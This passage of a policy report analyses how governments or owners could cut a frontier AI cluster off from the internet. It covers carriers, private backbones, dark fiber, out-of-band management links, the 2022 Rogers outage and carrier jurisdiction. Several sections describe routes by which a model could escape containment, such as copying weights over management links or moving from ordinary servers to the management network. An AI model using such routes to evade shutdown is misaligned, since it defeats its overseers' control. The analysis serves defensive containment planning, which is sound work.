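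The regulator would need ways to check what owners tell it. Carriers could file their own lists of circuits to the same building, and any mismatch would show that one of the lists was wrong. Latency tests could expose a false claim that a gateway was in another city. Updates would have to arrive within days. The regulator should keep the filings confidential because they would help someone sabotage the building.

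An owner could still leave a link out. If it rented the link from a carrier, the carrier's filing should reveal the omission. But if it laid its own fiber to another site, other companies might have no record of it.

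## How many separate connections does a frontier AI cluster have?

Operators of frontier clusters publish much less about who carries their traffic than about their chips and power supply. Statements from operators and their fiber suppliers suggest that a large cluster has a handful of cables leaving the site, some or all of which belong to the owner's private backbone. That backbone may connect to the internet in dozens of cities. Four or five companies might be able to cut the cluster off at the building, but hundreds might have to act to cut it off where the backbone meets the internet.

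### What operators say about named sites

Microsoft links its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta through its AI WAN, a wide-area network on fiber reserved for AI work. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company built some of this fiber and repurposed other cables it had acquired years earlier. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the AI WAN as separate from general cloud traffic, but the network also reaches older AI supercomputers and the rest of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). If other Azure data centers can exchange data with Fairwater, they could probably also relay its traffic to the internet.

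Microsoft says it added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, increasing its total by more than 25%. That figure doesn't show how many cables reach each site, because the industry counts every strand in a cable separately. The Texas company FiberLight (2026), for example, plans to lay 1.2 million fiber miles along 1,400 miles of route, which is about 860 strands. At that density, 120,000 fiber miles would cover 140 miles of route. In its two articles, Microsoft doesn't name a carrier or say whether the Fairwater sites buy their own transit.

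Cutting the AI WAN would interrupt a training run spread over both sites. The chips have to share their results with each other before each update to the model, so one slow link delays them all. A run confined to one building could continue.

OpenAI uses the flagship Stargate data center campus in Abilene, Texas. Its builder, Crusoe (2025), says the first phase runs on Oracle's cloud, so its internet traffic probably leaves through Oracle's network. FiberLight (2025) says it was Stargate's first fiber provider. Four months later it announced a third separate route into Abilene, in a project due to take just under two years. FiberLight doesn't say which of its routes enter the campus, or which other companies supply the campus.

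Microsoft acquired Crusoe's expansion site in Abilene, which was intended for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). Once the expansion opens, Abilene will have AI buildings on two companies' networks, so a disconnection order that named only the town or the builder could disconnect the wrong buildings.

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis also has more than one company behind it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease all of its computing capacity, according to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 1*, a directory entry that names no carrier for the site. A carrier looking for the cluster's addresses would have to find out whether they belonged to xAI or to its tenant.

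### Buildings that may buy no transit

The example facility has its own carriers, but a building on a cloud company's network, like the one in the cloud region above, may have none and send all its traffic over that company's backbone.

Where traffic leaves the backbone depends on the company's routing policy, and sometimes on what a customer pays for. *Understanding Cross-Cloud Interconnects* (2026), a set of measurements between Google's and Amazon's clouds, gives the example of a Google machine in Poland sending data to an Amazon machine in Madrid. On Google's premium tier, Google promises to carry the data over its own network and hand them to Amazon close to Madrid. On the standard tier, the data leave Google's network in Poland and enter Amazon's in Central Europe, and Amazon carries them to Spain. The standard tier was sometimes faster.

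Amazon's default is closer to the standard tier. Its customers' traffic enters and leaves Amazon's network near the data center unless they pay for a service that uses the backbone, according to *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet* (Arnold, He and colleagues, 2020). If Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, follows this default, networks close to the site would handle much of its public traffic. If those networks refused the traffic, Amazon could send it over its backbone instead.

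Such a switch would add little delay for users in many places. *Saving Private WAN* (2024) compared public internet paths with Microsoft's backbone from 21 Azure data centers on five continents. The internet path was faster in 34% of cases and at most 10 milliseconds slower in another 24%. The backbone was more than 25 milliseconds faster in only 23%. The data centers usually had several transit carriers available for the internet path. For many users, an owner that loses either kind of path can substitute the other.

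### How far peering alone can reach

Arnold's team measured how well the four leading cloud companies of the time could manage without large carriers. To do this, they first needed a list of each company's neighbors. Public routing data miss most neighbors, because a network normally passes a route learned from one peer only to its own customers. The team therefore rented machines in 49 cloud locations and ran traceroutes from them to every routable IPv4 prefix. This raised the number of Google's known peers from 818 to 7,757.

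They then built a model of the internet in which each cloud company announced a prefix and other networks passed it on according to the usual business rules. They removed the company's own transit carriers from the model, then all the tier-1 carriers, and finally the tier-2 carriers, large regional or global networks that sell transit but are not tier-1. After each step they counted the networks that still received the route.

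| Company | Peers found | Networks reached without its own transit carriers | Networks reached without any tier-1 or tier-2 carrier either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7,757 | 69,314 | 58,922 (86.9%) |
| Microsoft | 3,580 | 64,475 | 57,357 (84.6%) |
| IBM | 3,702 | 63,927 | 55,714 (82.2%) |
| Amazon | 1,389 | 62,831 | 50,867 (75.0%) |

The percentages come from the paper and are about two points higher than the counts divided by 69,488, the number of networks that a tier-1 carrier could reach in the model. The abstract's figure of over 76% for the cloud companies' reach is slightly too high for Amazon.

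McColo went offline when two carriers stopped serving it. In a model by Arnold and colleagues, about 85% of other networks would still have a path to Microsoft if every tier-1 and tier-2 carrier refused its routes. Amazon was more exposed than the other cloud providers. Without those carriers, the equivalent of about 5,900 networks depended on a single Brazilian provider to reach Amazon.

Microsoft and Google checked the study's lists of their peers and found that 85% to 89% of the entries were correct. Microsoft's records also showed that the study had missed 21% of Microsoft's neighbors, so the errors partly offset each other in the total. A bigger limitation is that the model shows whether a path exists but not whether it has room for the traffic. Removing all the large carriers at once would push their traffic onto links that weren't built to carry it. The counts also give a tiny network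 the same weight as a national provider with millions of users.

The data are six years old, and the cloud providers were becoming more independent at the time, with Amazon's figure up from 57.7% in 2015. Smaller companies had some of the same protection. *Unpacking a flattened Internet*, Arnold's 2020 summary for APNIC, counts 8,374 networks that could each reach at least 1,000 others without the large carriers. But 1,000 networks is less than 2% of the total, so an AI company with its own modest network could depend on transit almost as heavily as McColo did.

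### What a fiber lessor can see and stop

Owners often lease the fiber for their backbones from companies that also sell transit. Lumen, one of the carriers that announced a withdrawal from Russia in 2022, is expanding Anthropic's fiber network across North America as part of nearly $13 billion in private fiber contracts, according to its *Declares completion of turnaround and outlines multi-year growth plan* (2026). Demand for long-haul dark fiber from Zayo, another carrier, doubled in 2025. Large cloud companies and other carriers made 95% of the purchases of Zayo's long-haul fiber, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*.

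Dark fiber is a strand that the carrier leases without any equipment attached. The customer connects its own lasers and receivers at the two ends, so the carrier has much less control than it has over a transit customer. The table compares dark fiber with three services in which the carrier runs some of the equipment.

| Service | Who runs the equipment | What the carrier can see | How the carrier can stop it |
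|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Carrier's routers | Addresses on every packet | Close the session, filter or null-route |
| Managed private routing | Carrier's routers and software | Which sites exchange traffic, and how much | Change the configuration |
| Leased wavelength (one color of light on a shared fiber) | Carrier's optical equipment | Whether the channel works | Switch the channel off remotely |
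| Dark fiber | Customer, at both ends | Little, unless it taps the strand | Disconnect the strand by hand |

IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026) describes the gateway, an example of managed private routing, as a routing layer on Lumen's own fiber that connects companies and clouds privately. Lumen could stop one customer's traffic there remotely. To stop traffic on a dark fiber, it would usually have to send a technician to the right panel or splice. Long routes also need amplifiers about every 80 kilometers, and a lessor that houses and powers them could interrupt the link there too.

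A lessor that tapped the fiber would probably learn little, since large operators generally encrypt traffic between their sites. The lessor could not tell a routine backup from a model copying itself to another data center.

Fiber leases can run for 20 years and give the customer a right to particular strands, so a lessor that disconnected those strands without a legal order would risk a large claim for damages. The order would also need different wording from an order for transit, because Carrier A's routing staff can use an AS number and a list of prefixes to block traffic, but a technician can't use them to find a strand. If a carrier sells the owner both services, an order that identifies only the prefixes could leave the leased fiber working.

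### Counting the parties for the example facility

Counting the parties for the example facility takes a few assumptions. Suppose the owner leases the fiber for the private link from a company that is neither Carrier A nor Carrier B. The owner's backbone meets the internet in 20 cities, where it buys transit from a total of five carriers, including A and B. It also has ports at 20 exchanges, each with a different operator, and private interconnects with 200 other networks. These figures are illustrative, and small compared with the thousands of peers in the 2020 study.

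| Where the cut happens | Who has to act | Number of companies | Is the facility isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit at the building | Carriers A and B | 2 | No |
| All public links at the building | Carriers A and B, the exchange | 3 | No, the backbone still works |
| Every link at the building | Carriers A and B, the exchange, the fiber lessor | 4 | Yes |
| Every outside connection of the owner's network | 5 carriers, 20 exchanges, 200 peers | 225 | Only from outsiders |

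If a data center had only two carriers and no other links, as McColo did, cutting the connections in the first row would be enough to take it offline. The owner's backbone adds one company to those involved if the cut happens at the building, because every packet has to leave the building through one of the four links. It adds more than 200 if the cut happens elsewhere, because traffic on the backbone can leave through any of the owner's connections to other networks.

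The last row is also much harsher than it looks, because the 225 companies would have to refuse everything the owner sends, not just the facility's /22. If they rejected only the /22, the owner could relay the facility's traffic through another site and give it that site's addresses, much as a home router gives all the devices behind it one public address. Refusing everything would cut off all the owner's data centers from its customers, and the facility could still exchange data with the owner's other sites.

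Redundancy raises the number of companies that would have to act at the building. If the owner leased fiber from three companies instead of one, six companies in total would have to act. An out-of-band link through a mobile operator would add a seventh. An official could still telephone all seven in an afternoon if the list of links is complete.

No outside company has to act if the owner cooperates. If the owner refuses and has laid its own fiber, officials would have to enter the building or reach the far end of the fiber, because no outside company can disconnect the private link.

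A Fairwater site could be an extreme case. If it has no carrier ports and Microsoft owns the fiber, transit carriers have nothing to disconnect at the building. They could refuse Microsoft's traffic elsewhere, but that would disrupt Azure's other customers long before it isolated the site. Carriers have the least power over the companies that have bought the most fiber, which also run some of the largest clusters.

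A run that spans several sites increases the number of connections further. To isolate the whole cluster, a government could leave the fiber between sites in place, but it would have to close every other link at each site. To disconnect only one site, it would also have to cut that site's fiber to the others.

### When separate carriers share a trench

Connections bought under four contracts can share a cable in the ground. *Disjoint in Name Only* gives the hypothetical example of a company that buys a main link and a backup to Seattle from different carriers. An excavator near Chicago cuts one buried conduit, and both links fail because both carriers had leased fiber in it. The paper also mentions the 2001 Howard Street Tunnel fire in Baltimore, which affected several carriers at once.

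Carriers tend to lay fiber along the same railways and highways, and to lease strands from one another instead of digging their own trenches. Customers seldom learn the details. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) notes that providers restrict access to data about their networks for security reasons, so links that look independent can share a hidden weakness.

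Outsiders can measure some of the overlap. *Disjoint in Name Only* compared the buildings that 47 large operators list in PeeringDB. For each pair of operators, it divided the number of buildings that both list by the number that at least one lists. Two operators that list 10 and 12 buildings and share 2 would score 2 out of 20, or 0.10. The average was 0.094 for pairs from the same region of the world and 0.024 for pairs from different regions. One campus in Marseille housed 18 of the operators, and therefore 153 of the pairs.

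These figures concern buildings, not trenches, and two carriers can share a building without sharing a cable. Still, they suggest that a customer who chooses two carriers from the same region should ask both for their routes. A cluster's owner has more reason than most customers to ask. Microsoft says it spreads training over distant sites because it has to go where land and power are available, and Data Center Frontier warns that a site can be "power-rich while remaining connectivity-thin". FiberLight's emphasis on a third separate route into Abilene shows that its customers will pay to avoid thin connectivity.

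Even if carriers' fibers share a trench, an orderly cut requires each carrier to disable its own port, and each can restore service just as easily. A damaged conduit takes much longer to repair, and the damage would cut off every other customer with fiber in it. But an accident could isolate a cluster that seems to have several independent links, so the owner's plans for a controlled shutdown should allow for that.

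Connections to a cluster in the Gulf, such as Stargate UAE, the campus that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 for Abu Dhabi, may share a stretch at sea. Much of the region's traffic to other continents uses submarine cables, which often come ashore close together. *Disjoint in Name Only* examined 68 cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes and found that 31% to 100% of cable pairs, depending on the route, had landing points within the same 25-kilometer zone. Ten of the eleven pairs that were damaged together in 2024 also met this test, though it can't predict whether a particular accident will hit both cables in a pair.

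The operators of those cables would be a poor choice to cut off a cluster, because the cables also serve the rest of the region and the cluster's traffic might be only a few strands or wavelengths among many. Disconnecting the links at the campus would not affect anyone else's traffic.

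## Which links survive when the routes are withdrawn?

If every carrier drops the example facility's /22, any link that uses another company's addresses keeps working. This is usually the out-of-band link that engineers keep for emergencies. Security agencies advise operators to have one, so many large data centers probably do. It lets staff look after a facility that carriers have cut off, but it also means the facility is not fully isolated.

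### What an out-of-band network consists of

The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes two ways to separate management traffic from ordinary traffic. The safer one is a separate physical network with its own cables and switches. The cheaper one sends both kinds of traffic over the same cables and relies on configuration to keep them apart. If the example facility had chosen the cheaper design, its management traffic would stop whenever the shared links went down.

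Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) lists the usual parts of a separate management network. A console server connects to the serial port of each router and switch, so an engineer can type commands into a device that has lost all its network connections. Remote staff log in over an encrypted connection through a jump server, which can record what they do. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server when its operating system has crashed.

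AI clusters use the same arrangement. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of its published design for large clusters, describes a physically separate out-of-band network connected to the servers' management controllers. An engineer in another city could use that network to switch off the servers after carriers had disconnected the data center.

Cisco's guide recommends two management routers at each site, with circuits that run to two different places and share no cable route. For the most important sites, it recommends a mobile connection as another backup. It says management networks should be air-gapped, meaning cut off from other networks, but it includes a way for remote staff to connect. A facility that followed all of this advice would still have a path to the outside.

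### Who supplies the links

Most out-of-band systems themselves run over the internet, as the network engineer Mauch (2021) remarked in *Disaster Recovery Process* the day after Facebook's outage. An operator typically buys a second, smaller connection from a provider other than its main carriers. Equinix has listed out-of-band management among the uses of the internet access it sells in its buildings. The Boston data center operator Markley gives its customers a free gigabit link, according to Markley Group's *Out-of-Band Connectivity*.

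Elsewhere, the cost of out-of-band access can deter operators. In *OOB management options @ 60 Hudson & 1 Summer*, a discussion among network engineers, one said his company had declined a quote of about $900 a month for 10 megabits per second in a large Canadian data center. Others used mobile modems, but disagreed about whether they work inside thick concrete. One found reception in most data centers too poor to rely on, while another had seen good results from modems that use low frequencies. Some swapped access with a neighboring company in the same building, though a critic asked whom the staff would call when the link failed.

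A swap may have no contract or circuit number, so it would not appear in any carrier's records. But companies usually make swaps in shared buildings, and an AI company with its own campus has no other tenants to swap with.

| Management link | Does it work after the carriers drop the /22? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Through the facility's main network | Only over the private link | The fiber lessor |
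| Small circuit from Carrier A, using Carrier A's addresses | Yes | Carrier A, by disabling that circuit too |
| Connection from the building's operator | Yes | The building's operator |
| Mobile modem | Yes | The mobile company, by blocking the SIM card |
| Satellite terminal | Yes | The satellite company |

The second row is realistic. In *Equinix LA4*, DeVita (2020) recommended Cogent or Hurricane Electric to an operator who wanted a cheap out-of-band circuit, and both carriers also sell ordinary transit. As with leased fiber, an order to Carrier A that named only the /22 would leave the management circuit running.

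### Rogers loses its network, July 2022

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers lost its entire network and had no independent way to reach its own equipment. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), commissioned a review from the consultancy Xona Partners, published in 2024 as *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*.

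Rogers' mobile, home and business services all ran over one set of core routers. During the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade, staff deleted a filter that limited how many routes other routers passed to the core. The core routers received more routes than they could process and crashed. Rogers first rated the upgrade high risk, but its risk formula lowered the rating after the earlier phases went well, so this change didn't require a laboratory test.

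More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service. Many could not make emergency calls either, because the company's radio masts were still working and customers' phones did not switch to another network.

The review gives these times, counted from the deletion of the filter at 4:43 am Eastern time:

| Time elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The core routers can no longer process traffic |
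| 1 hour 17 minutes | Rogers' technology chief contacts two rival carriers |
| 2 hours 7 minutes | Staff reach the network operations center |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the emergency call network |
| About 5 hours | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites |
| About 14 hours | Engineers find the cause |
| About 26 hours | The outage ends, after a gradual restoration |

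Rogers's management network ran over the core routers that had crashed. The operations center and other important sites had no connection from another carrier, and most staff used Rogers phones, so they could hardly talk to one another. The company had to send people to the routers. Without error logs, engineers first looked for the fault in the core routers, but the faulty change was in the routers that fed them.

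Xona Partners concluded that the lack of independent access prolonged the outage. It is hard to say how much time a separate link would have saved, because Rogers had made several changes that night and its engineers would still have had to work out which one caused the failure.

Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and bought connections from other providers for its critical sites. Crisis staff now have phones on other networks. The review also suggested satellite links for the most strategic locations. In July 2025 Rogers told the regulator that it had carried out all the recommended measures, according to the case file in the CRTC's *General Information*.

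If carriers cut off a cluster, it would have one advantage over Rogers, because its routers and servers would still be running and anyone inside the building could manage them over the internal network. The owner's engineers elsewhere would be as helpless as Rogers' remote staff. The outcome would depend on how many people on site knew how to run the machines and whether they had a working phone.

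### What a thin link can carry

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Dividing 8 trillion by a link's speed in bits per second gives the shortest possible transfer time in seconds. The table compares this time with the time for a 10,000-word document of about 60 kilobytes.

| Link speed | One terabyte | 10,000 words |
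|---|---|---|
| 56 kilobits per second (a dial-up modem) | 4.5 years | 9 seconds |
| 2 megabits per second | 46 days | 0.24 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 0.05 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.005 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | Under a millisecond |

Real transfers take longer because addressing and lost packets use some of the capacity. But a model stored at half a byte per parameter would take half the time.

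Some management links run at 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. The operator DeVita advised wanted 100 megabits per second, with bursts up to a gigabit. Markley charges only for use above 2 megabits per second and ignores the busiest 5% of the month, so a customer can run the link at full speed for 36 hours a month without paying. The company offers this so that engineers can get logs and software patches quickly during an emergency, but in 36 hours the link could also carry about 16 terabytes, enough to copy a very large model many times over.

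A slower link would delay the theft or escape of a model by days or weeks, but it would not stop text from getting out. A link of 2 megabits per second can carry about 40,000 English words a second, far more than a model would need to send instructions to software or people outside.

A limit on volume would protect the model better than a limit on speed. If the supplier cut off the link each day after 100 megabytes, one terabyte would take 27 years to send out, while engineers could still exchange millions of words of commands and logs. The supplier would have to set the limit in its own equipment outside the building, because anyone who controlled the facility's routers could remove a limit set there. Large patches would have to come in on a disk.

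### Supervision or isolation

Staff who keep a management link can check temperatures, read error logs and shut servers down in order. They can also use a console session to see which of the facility's other ports are still up, and so whether the cut has worked.

The argument for removing the link is that a model might be able to use it too, if the machines running the model can reach the management network. NSA warns against letting the management network share a login server with the main network, because an intruder who takes over that server can move from one network to the other. A model that controlled ordinary servers in the cluster might get out the same way. Cisco recommends strict lists of who may connect to each device, and advises against giving management ports a default route, which lets a device send packets to any destination. These precautions would help to contain a model,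 provided that nobody had relaxed them and the model had not obtained an engineer's password.

Governments encourage operators to build more of these networks. In joint guidance, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand advise communications companies to use a physically separate management network. They issued the guidance in response to hackers linked to China. A rule banning outside management links at AI data centers would make the data centers harder to defend against ordinary intruders and slower to repair after mistakes like Rogers'.

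It seems better to keep the links and decide in advance when to cut them. If engineers are confident that the model has no access to the management network, the links are worth keeping, with the supplier's limit in place. If they can't tell, they should cut the links with everything else and rely on people inside the data center. Those people would need a phone on a network that the cut does not affect, as Rogers' staff did.

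An owner could also leave the link unplugged until someone on site connects it at the request of a known colleague. This would be slower in a routine failure, so suppliers advertise links that stay connected. Customers can use Markley's always-on link without calling anyone first.

### Unplugging the cables

Someone inside the building can disconnect a facility without any carrier's help. In a shared data center, carriers' cables usually end in a meet-me room, where the building's operator joins them to its customers' equipment. Equinix's *Customer Connect* describes a cable that runs from the point where the carrier's responsibility ends to the customer's racks. One of the operator's technicians could unplug all of one customer's cables in the room and leave the other customers connected.

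A company's own AI campus may have no such room, but outside cables still have to enter the building somewhere, and they usually end on a panel near the fiber entry. Unplugging them there cuts off the private backbone as well as the carriers, no matter who owns the fiber.

| | Carrier disables its port | Unplugging in the meet-me room | Unplugging at the fiber entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | The carrier's engineers, from anywhere | The building's operator, and technicians it admits | The site's owner, and technicians it admits |
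| How to verify it | Ask the carrier, then test from inside | Inspect the panel, then test from inside | Inspect the panel, then test from inside |
| How to reverse it | One command | Plug the cable back in | Plug the cable back in |
| What it leaves working | Every other link | Wireless links, and cables that bypass the room | Wireless links, and cables that enter elsewhere |

When a fiber is unplugged, the carrier at the far end immediately notices the loss of light. Officials can use this to check the cut without trusting the building's staff, but it doesn't prove that the cable is unplugged. The light also disappears if the facility switches off its laser, which software can switch on again. Officials need to see the unplugged cable to know that a person would have to reconnect it. They could then lock the panel, or seal it so that any reconnection would be visible.

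Unplugging is quick to reverse if the panel has accurate labels. Cisco recommends that every port's description include the circuit number and the equipment at the other end, which would help a technician find the right cables and reconnect them correctly. Cutting a cable with a saw would be worse, because someone would then have to splice each strand by hand.

The main drawback is the time it takes to get a qualified person to the panel. Rogers needed more than two hours to get staff to its own operations center, and Facebook's building security slowed its engineers in 2021. Xona Partners says operators should keep people close to the sites they consider critical. An AI data center probably has technicians on site around the clock, but they would need a list of which cables to pull and the owner's authority to disconnect a facility worth billions of dollars.

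That list has to include the management circuits. Cisco advises operators to put important management cables on separate panels where practical, so that one accident doesn't disconnect them all. A technician who cleared only the main panel might therefore leave one connected. Mobile modems and satellite terminals don't use the panels, so the technician would have to find and unplug those separately.

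## Who owns the main transit carriers, and which states can reach them?

A government that can't send someone to unplug a data center's cables has to act through the carriers at the other end, and it can only give orders to those within its reach. Five of the ten largest transit carriers in a widely used ranking are American, and the other five operate in the United States, so the US government's orders would affect more of the internet's core than any other government's. They would have the least effect on a cluster in China, where state-owned companies run the international connections.

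### Working out who is tier-1

There is no official list of tier-1 carriers, partly because most of the contracts that would show who pays whom are secret. Definitions also differ, and some exclude Cogent because it has no IPv6 routes to Hurricane Electric.

CAIDA, a research center at the University of California San Diego, infers the contracts between networks from public routing data. It assumes that networks buy transit to reach the whole internet, that the top carriers all peer with one another, and that no network is indirectly its own customer. Suppose Lumen and Arelion are both top carriers, and the data show that Lumen learned a route from Arelion, which had learned it from a smaller network. Arelion wouldn't pass one peer's routes to another, because it would then carry traffic between them for free. The smaller network is therefore probably Arelion's customer. *What's in a Ranking?*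 (Huffaker, 2015) also relies on the argument that commercial carriers don't give transit away.

CAIDA's method makes mistakes. It lists 6,507 customers, 74 peers and one provider for Lumen, although Lumen is a tier-1 carrier, which by definition has no provider. The listed provider may be a misread link or an unusual arrangement.

CAIDA ranks networks by customer cone, which is a network together with its customers, their customers and so on. CAIDA counts 54,691 networks in Lumen's cone. The routing-data site bgp.tools counted 66,202 in March 2026, about a fifth more, so these figures are approximate.

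Cones also overlap, since a network with two carriers is in both carriers' cones. Lumen's cone shows how many networks can reach the internet through Lumen, but many of them also have other carriers.

### Fifteen carriers and their owners

The table lists 14 carriers usually counted as tier-1, plus Hurricane Electric, which buys some transit but has a larger customer cone than most of them. The ranks may be about two years old, since CAIDA already had the same figures for Lumen in October 2024. The project has no dedicated funding, according to CAIDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Owners and state stakes are as of 2025.

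| Carrier | AS number | Home | Main owners | Significant state stake | Rank at CAIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen | 3356 | United States | Public shareholders | None | 1 |
| Arelion | 1299 | Sweden | Polhem Infra, an investment company | All, through Swedish public pension funds | 2 |
| GTT | 3257 | United States | Investors who took over in its bankruptcy | None known | 3 |
| Cogent | 174 | United States | Public shareholders | None | 4 |
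| NTT | 2914 | Japan | Public shareholders and the state | About one-third | 5 |
| Hurricane Electric | 6939 | United States | Private owners | None known | 6 |
| Tata Communications | 6453 | India | Tata group (majority) | None since 2021 | 7 |
| Zayo | 6461 | United States | Investment firms DigitalBridge and EQT | None known | 8 |
| Sparkle | 6762 | Italy | Telecom Italia, which agreed in 2025 to sell it | 70% under the agreed sale | 9 |
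| PCCW Global | 3491 | Hong Kong | HKT, part of the PCCW group | China Unicom owns about 18% of PCCW | 10 |
| Orange | 5511 | France | Public shareholders and the state | About 23% | 12 |
| Telxius | 12956 | Spain | Telefónica (majority) | Spain owns 10% of Telefónica | 15 |
| Deutsche Telekom | 3320 | Germany | Public shareholders and the state | About 28% | 17 |
| AT&T | 7018 | United States | Public shareholders | None | 31 |
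| Verizon | 701 | United States | Public shareholders | None | 37 |

AT&T and Verizon rank low because a cone counts networks, and their millions of household customers have no AS numbers. Their cones on bgp.tools are small for the same reason, at 5,322 networks for Verizon and 4,781 for AT&T, less than a tenth of Lumen's.

In 2025, Telecom Italia agreed to sell 70% of Sparkle to Italy's finance ministry and the rest to the Italian carrier Retelit. Lumen agreed to sell its home fiber business to AT&T but kept its backbone. At the end of the year, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy DigitalBridge, which would give Zayo a Japanese part-owner. Zayo planned to take over Crown Castle's fiber business in mid-2026, according to Converge Digest. None of these deals would move a carrier's headquarters to another country.

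In an earlier purchase, Cogent acquired Sprint's network, AS 1239, from which Sprint had disconnected it in 2008. Hurricane Electric's *Networks*, a list of American networks, shows AS 1239 under Cogent.

State shareholdings matter less than the table may suggest. Germany's 28% of Deutsche Telekom gives it votes at shareholder meetings, but ministers can't use those votes to have a customer's port closed the same day. They would need a law that lets them order a disconnection, and that law would apply equally to carriers the state has no stake in. Full ownership matters more when the government also appoints the managers, as in China. Sweden's pension funds own all of Arelion, but they hold it as an investment.

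### Where the largest carriers are based

IPinfo's *Which networks matter most on the internet?* gives a second ranking. Its infrastructure rank combines the number of internet paths that cross a network with the number of its routers that traceroutes find. IPinfo keeps the exact weights and some of its data sources secret. The table compares this ranking, as published in June 2026, with CAIDA's.

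| Headquarters | Top ten at CAIDA | Top ten at IPinfo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5: Lumen, GTT, Cogent, Hurricane Electric, Zayo | 5: Lumen, Hurricane Electric, Cogent, Comcast, AT&T |
| European Union | 2: Arelion, Sparkle | 1: Arelion |
| Asia | 3: NTT, Tata, PCCW Global | 2: Airtel, China Telecom |
| Not identified | 0 | 2 |

IPinfo publishes these ranks only for the top 50 networks by a score that also counts users. The two missing networks are probably wholesale carriers with few users of their own.

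The two rankings agree on the American share but differ on which Asian carriers are at the top. China Telecom is ninth in IPinfo's ranking, but in CAIDA's, its main network is 118th and its international network is 32nd.

Seven of CAIDA's top ten carriers have their headquarters in G7 countries: the five American carriers, NTT and Sparkle. Arelion would be the eighth if Sweden or the EU acted with the G7. The G7 can't order a carrier to do anything, so each government would have to use its own law.

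The eight carriers would not be enough to isolate a data center outside the G7. Suppose the facility has one local carrier, which buys transit from Lumen, Arelion and Tata, and the eight carriers reject the facility's prefix from every neighbor. Networks that depend entirely on those eight can't reach it. Networks that also buy from Tata or PCCW Global, or that peer directly with the local carrier, still can. A facility whose owner has its own backbone and thousands of peers would lose even less connectivity, as Arnold and colleagues' model of the large cloud companies suggests.

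### Home law, location and licenses

A carrier has to obey the laws of the countries where it operates as well as those of its home country. NTT is Japanese, but Hurricane Electric's list shows its global network under an American company, NTT America, Inc. If an American court ordered NTT America to drop a customer in Texas, the company would have to comply even if the Japanese government objected. If the Japanese government ordered the parent company to drop that customer and the American government objected, NTT America would face conflicting instructions.

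The law of a parent company's home country can reach its routers abroad because engineers at headquarters can usually configure them remotely. For example, American law could have covered the links outside Russia that Cogent and Lumen kept open to Russian carriers in 2022, if Washington had chosen to close them. But the country where a router is located may forbid the change, and its police can enter the building.

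A country's law applies to routers on its territory, whoever owns them. Germany could order an American carrier to close a port in Frankfurt, but it would have more trouble getting the carrier to close a port in Warsaw, through which the customer might stay connected.

Governments can also put pressure on foreign carriers through licensing, because a carrier must meet the license conditions to stay in the market. Losing a license usually ends the company's business in that market, so regulators revoke licenses rarely and slowly. The best-documented revocations are those by US regulators.

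### The FCC and the Chinese carriers

Section 214 of the US Communications Act requires telecommunications carriers to get permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they build or operate interstate or international lines. In 2019 the FCC refused China Mobile's American subsidiary a license for international service. It revoked the authorizations of China Telecom Americas in 2021 and those of China Unicom Americas, Pacific Networks and ComNet in 2022. Appeals courts upheld the three revocation orders between 2022 and 2024.

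The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) summarizes the agency's reasons, which were that the Chinese government could use these companies to monitor, disrupt or misroute American communications, and that no agreement on safeguards would be enough. The FCC also noted that China Telecom's network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months at a time, sometimes including US government traffic.

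The revocations affected the companies' internet business much less than their wording suggests. Section 214, as currently interpreted, covers telephone and similar carrier services but not services based on the Internet Protocol. In 2024 the FCC extended the revocations to internet service as part of its net neutrality rules, but a federal appeals court blocked those rules in 2025, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on Chinese carriers. A company that has lost its section 214 authorization can therefore still exchange internet traffic in the United States.

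This gap also limits what the FCC could do to an American carrier in an emergency. If Carrier A refused to disconnect the example facility, revoking its section 214 authorization would not in itself stop it from selling internet transit. Revocation would stop its telephone business, so the threat might still work on a company like AT&T. Carriers that land submarine cables in the United States need a separate license for the cable, whatever kind of traffic it carries.

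Since 1999 the FCC has let domestic carriers operate without applying individually. In April 2026 it proposed withdrawing this blanket permission from companies on the Covered List, which names equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The earlier revocations had left the permission with the affected companies' affiliates and subsidiaries.

The proposal also raises the possibility of banning interconnection with listed companies, including at their data centers, gateways and points of presence (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority*, 2026). A point of presence is a site where a carrier keeps equipment to connect with customers and other networks. Such a ban would affect internet traffic directly, because American carriers could no longer connect to the Chinese companies' equipment.

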